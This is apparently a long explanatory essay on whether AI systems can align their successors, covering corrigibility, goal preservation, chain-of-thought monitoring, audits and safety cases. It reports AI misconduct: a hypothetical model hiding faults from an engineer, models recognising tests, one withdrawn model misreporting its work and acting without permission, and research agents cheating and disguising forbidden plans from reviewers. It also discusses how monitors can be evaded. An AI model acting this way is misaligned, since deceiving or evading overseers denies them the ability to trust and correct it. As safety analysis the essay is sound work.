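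Another approach gives up certainty. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász, 2013) shows that a system which assigns probabilities to statements can have almost exact information about its own probabilities. With fully exact information, it would contradict itself over the sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability below 50%". If it gave the sentence less than 50%, the sentence would be true and the system should give it 100%. A probability of 50% or more would make the sentence false, so the system should give it zero. A small margin of uncertainty about its own probabilities removes the contradiction, because the system can give the sentence exactly 50% without being able to determine whether that probability is slightly below 50%.

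The margin can be arbitrarily small but never zero. The more serious limitation is that the proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them, so no machine could use them as they stand.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, does give an algorithm. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them over time, so that no trader with limited computing power could make unlimited profits by betting against it while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an algorithm comes to trust its later self. Roughly,

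$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \,\big|\, \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

Conditional on later being more than 95% confident in a statement, the algorithm is at least about 95% confident in it now. It doesn't need to know the reasons for its later confidence, which comes close to what Vingean reflection asks for. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The guarantee also applies to the same algorithm run for longer, whereas a successor may have a different design. And because it covers beliefs rather than goals, a system could trust its successor's judgement about which bridges will stand and still have no assurance that the successor would aim to keep them standing.

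An agent can also trust its future versions too much. In Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, an agent has to press a button once, on any day. If it can prove each day that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, it can wait. If every later version reasons the same way, none of them ever presses the button.

### Trained networks do not act on proofs

One could object that all this is irrelevant to real AI systems. When Claude edits a training script, it runs experiments and judges the results rather than first searching for a proof in formal arithmetic. Human engineers work the same way, and they have built reliable machines for centuries without proving that their own reasoning is sound.

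The objection is right that Löb's theorem applies to formal theories and doesn't stop a network from building a successor. MIRI's researchers used proof-based agents as simplified models in which they could state the problem exactly, not as a design they expected companies to use. Someone who cites the Löbian obstacle as a reason today's models can't build aligned successors has misunderstood it.

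But the problem the obstacle makes precise remains. A network that builds a more capable network can't predict everything the new network will do either, so it needs another reason to trust it. It might test the successor, but tests cover a limited range of conditions, and a successor that differs from its parent may fail outside that range. It might instead reason that the successor is reliable because the two think alike. This is weak evidence, because a parent with a blind spot about weak joints will overlook the same blind spot in its successor. No theorem supports this comparison with step 3, but the problem is familiar in people too. A person who wonders whether her judgement is sound has only that judgement to consult, unless she asks somebody else.

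The survival arithmetic also matters more without proofs. In a line of proof-based systems, every approved successor is safe if the theory is sound and describes the world correctly, so the line succeeds or fails as a whole. When approval relies on experimental evidence, each generation has its own chance of error. This matters for anyone who plans to have AI systems do the alignment research for their successors.

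### When a system keeps its goals

A system that modifies itself seems to have an advantage over one that builds something new, since it can leave its goals unchanged. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that such a system will usually try to preserve its goals. It judges a possible change by its present goals, and a future self with different goals would nearly always serve those worse. In his example, somebody alters a machine that loves books so that it enjoys burning them. The altered machine would destroy books rather than merely stop collecting them, so the original has a strong reason to resist the change. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as a system so short of memory that it gives up part of its goals to save space.

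*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan and colleagues, shows when the argument holds. It distinguishes agents by how they evaluate the future. Suppose an AI that designs bridges scores an average of 0.6 points a year for sound bridges, and could rewrite its goal to score 1 point every year whatever happens. After the rewrite, it would have no reason to design bridges.

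| How the designer rates a future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have at that time | 0.6 | 1 | Rewrites the goal |
| By its present goal, without foreseeing that a rewrite will change its conduct | 0.6 | 0.6 | Has no preference, so may rewrite the goal by accident |
| By its present goal, foreseeing the change in its conduct | 0.6 | 0 | Keeps the goal |

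Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates them using its current goal. "Harmless" here means that the agent won't abandon its goal, so an agent that starts with a bad goal will keep it.

Their agents are also ideally rational and decide whether to change. A neural network's goals, if it has any, can change because a developer trains it further, whatever the network would prefer. A network that trains its own successor would have the same difficulty human developers have now. It may want the successor to share its goal but fail to train it to do so. Omohundro's argument gives a reason to expect the network to try, but trying does not close the gap in Christiano's definition.

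Preserving a goal perfectly across successors isn't enough if the goal refers to someone's approval. If the designer and 50 successors all keep trying to win the town engineer's approval, the early ones may have to design sound bridges to get it, while the later ones can get it by fooling her.

The condition in the last row of the table does not prevent this. A system that foresees everything and judges by its present goal will not rewrite that goal, but it has no reason to avoid changing the engineer, because her approval counts just as much afterwards. A goal that refers to the joints themselves avoids this problem, provided the goal still has a meaning in the successor's model of the world.

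### Correction and shutdown as an inherited property

If people might have given the first system the wrong goal, they need to be able to change it later, and Omohundro's argument suggests that the system will resist. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, 2015) describes how a system should behave instead. A corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to correct it or shut it down, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive the people who might do so. It repairs broken safety measures, such as an off switch, or at least reports them. It also preserves people's ability to correct or shut down whatever it builds or turns itself into. This last requirement makes corrigibility an inherited property in the sense defined above.

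Soares and colleagues tested an earlier idea of Armstrong's, which was to make a system indifferent to its off switch. The system has a normal goal, $U_N$, and a shutdown goal, $U_S$, which it should pursue if somebody presses the switch. To remove any reason to cause or prevent a press, the designer adds a compensating amount to the second case, so that the system expects to do equally well in both. For a first action $a$, such as building a successor, the compensation is

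$$\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}, a].$$

With this added, the expected value of $a$ is $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a]$, whether or not anyone presses the switch. The system therefore chooses its first action as though nobody will press it.

A system that gives no separate weight to the case where somebody presses its off switch may build a successor without one. Suppose that a successor with a working off switch would achieve 99 units of the normal goal, and one without a switch would achieve 100 because it is slightly simpler. The system would build the one without the switch, without any hostility to the people who wanted the switch. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

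In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) adds a safety layer to an agent of any level of capability and proves that, in a large set of simple model worlds, the agent does not resist changes to its goals. The layer also gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer's key elements, whereas an indifferent agent would let them lapse. The proof covers only worlds that are not hostile, because an attacker may be strong enough to break the layer. Holtman left open how an agent should degrade safely after a successful attack.

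A decade after *Corrigibility*, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) made the successor requirement a formal condition called "corrigible progeny", under which any agent that a system builds must also respect shutdown commands. Nayebi scores an agent's actions separately on each of several values, including deference to people and success at its task, and weights the scores so that a gain on a less important value can't make up for a loss on a more important one. For example, if the task earns at most 1 point and disobeying a shutdown command loses 100, disobedience is never worthwhile, however well the agent does the task. RLHF, by contrast, usually combines everything into one learned score. Nayebi keeps the set of values small because he had shown in related work that alignment becomes intractable as the number of objectives grows, even for agents with unlimited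 computing power.

His first theorem shows that the agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of a game in which a person can switch it off and neither of them sees the whole situation. Another theorem extends the guarantee to agents that create further agents over many steps. If the agent has learned each score with a mean-squared error of $\varepsilon$, and its planning falls short of the best possible by $\varepsilon$, the probability that it violates any of the safety conditions stays below a calculable bound.

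This is the closest thing so far to a proof that a safety property can pass from parent to successor without perfect components, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. The theorem discounts later steps, so it offers the least assurance about the most distant descendants. It also requires the agent to have learned the scores accurately. Nayebi acknowledges that the remaining risk of reward hacking depends on the coverage of the training data and the quality of evaluation. If people who label examples of "deference" overlook subtle manipulation, the learned score will not account for it, and every successor that inherits the score will have the same flaw. These failures would occur together, unlike the independent failures in the survival arithmetic.

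Nayebi also proves that being corrigible and being of net benefit to people are logically independent. A system could accept every shutdown command but do harm until somebody gives one, or do a great deal of good while refusing to stop. His design secures both only if people are reasonably vigilant. On the changed-judge question, whether a system would let the town engineer stop it doesn't depend on her skill. But the off switch protects the town only if she can tell when to use it, and she may never see a reason to stop a successor whose bridge designs she can't assess.

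## How to test for a property people cannot judge directly

If a definition of alignment leaves out the judge, the town engineer can't use it to decide when to turn a system off, because she may have no way to find out whether the system meets it.

### Two systems that pass every inspection

Suppose two AI systems, Ash and Birch, design bridges. Ash is trying to give the council what it wants, while Birch is trying to keep costs down. Birch designs sound bridges whenever the engineer would notice a fault, and hides a weak joint whenever she wouldn't. Ash is aligned by Christiano's definition and Birch is not, but they produce the same drawings for every design she can judge, so labelled data cannot separate them, just as it cannot separate the two reporters. An objector may say that if nobody can observe the difference, the word "aligned" is meaningless here, or at least useless.

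The charge that such a property is meaningless is the easier one to answer, because a claim can be clear even when nobody can check it directly. "This composite will crack within 80 years" is a clear claim about a bridge, although nobody can watch the bridge for that long before opening it. To test the claim, engineers heat and load samples of the composite so that they age faster, then use a theory of ageing to infer from weeks of laboratory results how the composite in the bridge will hold up over decades.

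To show that the definition is also useful, someone has to find evidence on which Ash and Birch would differ. If a system passes a test, the odds that it is like Ash rather than Birch become

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{Ash})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{Birch})}.$$

Suppose the system is equally likely to be Ash or Birch. Both are certain to pass an inspection of designs that the engineer can judge, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds are still even after 10,000 inspections. Passing a test that Ash passes 95% of the time and Birch 20% of the time would raise the probability that the system is Ash to 83%, and passing a second, independent test of the same quality would raise it to 96%. But if every system that passes the first test also passes the second, the second adds nothing. Indirect evidence therefore requires an observation that would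 probably differ for Birch, and a good reason to believe the estimate of how often Birch would pass.

Ordinary inspection can still catch Birch, because Birch can misjudge what the engineer will notice. If it wrongly expects to get away with a weak joint in one design out of 100, she has a 99.3% chance of catching it at least once in 500 designs. If it does so in only one design out of 100,000, her chance is 0.5%. The objection therefore gets stronger as systems get better at predicting their judges.

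### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced one kind of indirect test in 2023, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know whether a strong model that learns from a weaker supervisor picks up the truth or the supervisor's mistakes. A small model stood in for the human supervisor and labelled a set of questions, and a much larger model trained on its labels. For comparison, the researchers also trained the larger model on the correct answers, which gave a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

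$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60 out of 100, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 60 and have a PGR of zero. A student that scores 75 must have correctly answered at least 15 of the 40 questions the supervisor got wrong.

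On questions with an answer key, PGR directly measures whether a student overcomes its teacher's errors. For questions that nobody can answer, it is only a proxy, because calculating the ceiling and the other two scores requires known answers. Researchers have to assume that a student that overcomes a small model's mistakes on familiar questions would also overcome people's mistakes on unfamiliar ones. But people's mistakes may be easier to copy, because the human writing a model is trained on contains many examples of them.

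A faulty answer key can reverse the result. Suppose a test has 100 true-or-false questions, and the people who wrote the key got ten wrong because of a common misconception.

| Student | Correct answers | Score by the faulty key |
|---|---|---|
| Sees through the misconception on all ten | 75 | 65 |
| Shares the misconception on all ten | 75 | 85 |

The two students know equally much, but the test favours the one that repeats what people believe.

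### Models that audit other models

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike calls automated auditing the best measure of alignment so far, though "very imperfect". One AI model, the auditor, receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant for the dark web, and tries to get the target model to misbehave. A separate judge model then rates the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic released that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still.

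An audit score is a proxy for what a model is trying to do. A judge model produces the score by rating behaviour in situations the auditor thought of, and it may overlook the same joints as the engineer. Relying on the score also means assuming that the target behaves the same way in an audit as in use. This is doubtful because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and Birch would pass any audit it recognised.

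Tests of this general kind can catch faults. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems on why the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. In alignment tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. But two months earlier, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described failures that the company's evaluations had missed and that came to light only when staff used a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests, but this remedy depends on somebody noticing the failure.

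When models audit other models, the audit also depends on the auditors' own motives. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that people can use models to monitor other models because they have so far seen no very significant scheming or collusion. The essay warns that if models became schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

### Models with a fault that researchers built in

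To find out how often Birch would pass a test, researchers can train a similar model to have a known fault and see whether their methods detect it. They call such models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other convenient species that biologists study. Because the researchers introduced the fault, they know it is there even when the model's ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal it.

Suppose researchers build 60 models with a fault, and an auditing method finds the fault in all of them. Its true miss rate for models of that kind is then probably below 5%. Because the researchers know which models have the fault, they are measuring the defined property, but in different systems from the one the council wants to use. Applying the result to the council's system requires assuming that accidental faults resemble the ones people build.

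*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives a reason to doubt this assumption for future systems. Hubinger writes that the misaligned models seen so far have been easy to detect, partly because they wrote out their misaligned reasoning. He expects more capable models to hide their misalignment better. He worries most about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because these tasks reward a model for gaining resources and influence. Developers had done little such training when he wrote, so he wanted researchers to build model organisms of the resulting faults before those faults appeared on their own.

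Researchers can also use model organisms to study how traits spread. In an experiment that Hubinger recounts, they trained a model on invented documents about AI systems that flatter reward models in many ways. They then trained it to show some of these habits, and it showed the others too. He hopes the same can happen with good traits. Developers would teach a model what an aligned model is like and train the traits that are easy to oversee, and the model would pick up the rest without being trained on them directly. If this worked reliably, it would give some reason to expect good conduct where nobody can judge it. The experiment shows that training some traits can bring out related ones, but it hasn't shown that developers can choose which set of traits a model learns.

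### Looking inside the network

Ash and Birch produce the same drawings for different reasons, so a definition based on what a system is trying to do suggests looking for those reasons. Interpretability research studies how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Birch must somehow represent whether the engineer will notice a joint, but finding that representation wouldn't be enough to show that Birch is misaligned, because Ash might also predict what she will overlook in order to label the drawings more clearly.

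Researchers could distinguish Birch from Ash by changing each system's internal estimate from "she will notice" to "she won't" and asking for the same bridge again. Birch's new design would have a weak joint, but Ash's would be sound. This experiment would come closer to measuring the defined property than any inspection of finished drawings. It assumes that the researchers have found the right representation and can change it without disturbing anything else, and that the system's concepts are similar enough to theirs for "she will notice" to correspond to something in the system.

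Hubinger argues that internal evidence may hold up better than behaviour as models improve. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly in an evaluation, but it is not clearly better at avoiding thoughts about the fact that it is acting. His argument shows that internal evidence need not get worse, but not that it is already good enough. Pachocki compares the field with neuroscience, where researchers discover how small mechanisms work but cannot fully describe the whole system. If a search finds no sign of Birch's reasoning, the researchers may have looked in the wrong place. The natural way to find out how often that happens is to run the same search on model organisms, but this again assumes that built-in faults resemble accidental ones.

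### Reading what a model writes while it thinks

Many current models reason step by step in ordinary language before they answer, producing a written chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, calls this a unique opportunity to watch for an intention to misbehave. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, one agent wrote in its chain of thought that the exploit was outside the intended scope. An investigator who saw only its actions might have concluded that it had misunderstood its task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

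Monitoring a model's written reasoning assumes that the model needs to write down whatever matters and doesn't disguise it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons to believe this. The design of current models forces them to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and they have difficulty keeping information out of it even when told to. Developers can help by rewarding only the result, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to make its reasoning look innocent.

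Pachocki described this as OpenAI's main bet for checking how its models generalise. In September 2026 he wrote that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing", for these reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line between reasoning they reward and reasoning they leave alone.
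- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models have become much smarter even when they write nothing down.

Korbak had warned of similar threats a year earlier, including reasoning that drifts away from readable English or happens inside the network rather than in text. Pachocki thinks better training and monitors with access to the network's internals might make up for the loss.

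Written reasoning is therefore another proxy, and it is a better one when the misconduct is more difficult. An attack on another company's servers takes many steps to plan, but Birch may not need to write down a thought as short as "Leave the joint thin, since she won't check it."

### A researcher people can still check, or training they cannot evaluate

Leike proposes building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well, then leaving it the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. Because the model would be roughly at human level and working in its makers' own field, they could read and understand what it did. He reasons that if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, such a model can too. Where progress can be scored, for example by PGR or an audit, the model could work to raise the score. If it is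 poor at predicting which ideas are promising, it could try many and replicate the interesting results repeatedly.

The plan reduces how much people have to judge without direct evidence, but they still need to know whether the researcher is an Ash or a Birch. Reading its work helps, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it. Reading helps less when the argument rests on experiments that the same model designed, ran and summarised.

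Hubinger also thinks that handing the research over to AI is a very good plan. He doubts it will spare people the hard part, because they have to align the automated researcher first, and because research may still need a lot of human work when the hard problems arrive. He expects a stage at which developers can no longer reliably tell whether training has succeeded. They would then have to "one-shot" alignment, meaning choose a training setup they are already confident in. Their strongest evidence would probably be that the same setup had worked on model organisms. That evidence comes from testing the method rather than the system itself, so whether it shows the system is aligned depends on how well the method carries over. Pachocki gives a reason for caution in his essay, where he writes that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise and that one seems unlikely soon without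 help from more powerful AI.

Leike and Hubinger disagree more about timing than methods. Leike's plan works if a trustworthy automated researcher arrives while people can still follow its work. When he wrote, people could still follow most model outputs. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes a similar worry from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human level. *Four fake graphs* objects to handing over the research even to a model that is aligned enough for the job. It argues that progress will take many rounds of experiment rather than one clever idea, and that people will meanwhile use AI systems where the stakes are increasingly high.

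A reader's reply to Leike's essay raises a different problem. Human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If one model or a few closely related ones did most of the research, the same mistakes would tend to recur, and no independent check would catch them. The errors would also be hard to isolate, because a model makes small judgement calls throughout its work, such as which results to plot and which patterns to mention. The reader expects these errors to become more common as models go beyond what people have shown them.

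Leike suggests repeating results, but adding checkers doesn't remove a mistake they all share, like the one the panel of engineers all learned at college. Copies of one model are especially likely to share mistakes. Models from other companies would help only to the extent that they had learned to judge differently. Debate wouldn't remove the problem either if both debaters and the judge were copies with the same blind spot.

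### Automated research on failures with a score

Anthropic has tried part of Leike's plan. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Each problem had three to five benchmarks. Five agents at a time spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to train a small model, seeing how it scored and trying again.

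For each benchmark, the researchers measured the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, then calculated the share of that gap that training closed. This resembles PGR, except that PGR's upper limit is the score the model achieves when it learns from correct answers. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gets 20%, while one that closes 90% of the first gap and none of the second gets zero.

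For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held up in automated audits too. On the seven problems where 28 experienced researchers had supplied ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest. The human researchers had up to eight hours and no chance to revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy results.

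Another trial was closer to the case of an AI system aligning its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it reached 65% on an audit that covered all ten problems, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The 65% probably overstates the result, because Sonnet 5 was working to raise its score on the same audit.

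All these scores are proxies, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that the gains did not generalise when agents worked on a single benchmark, so a method can score well without improving what the benchmark is meant to measure. The ten problems were suitable because people had already recognised them and built tests for them. If nobody has noticed a fault, there is no benchmark for it and the agents have no score to improve. The study is good evidence that AI can speed up work on known faults, but it doesn't test whether AI can be trusted with the unknown faults that the objection is about.

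The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually they resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the confirmed cases became a method the researchers reported. The same model, Opus 4.8, ran the agents, reviewed their code before each run and confirmed the suspected cheating afterwards. The count of 39 therefore leaves out any cheating that Opus 4.8 tends not to recognise, the kind of shared blind spot that Leike's reader had in mind.

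### Safety cases

When no single test is decisive, a developer can set out all the evidence and say why it is sufficient. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long relied on safety cases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, OpenAI would like this documentation to be a full safety case, but it calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability makes models more complex in ways that are hard to foresee.

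The guidelines cover only training, not later use, but they address several of the weaknesses described above. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the automated graders that reward a model shouldn't see its reasoning, and developers should track whether models recognise tests and set limits on how much test recognition they accept. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes how a second staff member writes a dissenting report on each safety case, and the training team has to respond. Each senior reviewer can then veto the run. A dissenting report is a sensible answer to correlated errors, provided its author doesn't rely on the same AI model as the team.

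A safety case supports the claim that a system's risk is acceptable, which is different from the claim that the system is aligned. If Birch works in a sealed environment and can't build anything, a developer could make a sound safety case for training it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases but still can't fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on containing models during training. Evidence of alignment is one part of a safety case, and it still consists of the proxies.

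Writing the argument down at least shows which assumptions the proxies need, so people can decide what to do when one fails. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Under such a rule, developers who lost that ability would have to restore it before building anything more powerful, even if every system they had inspected looked like Ash.
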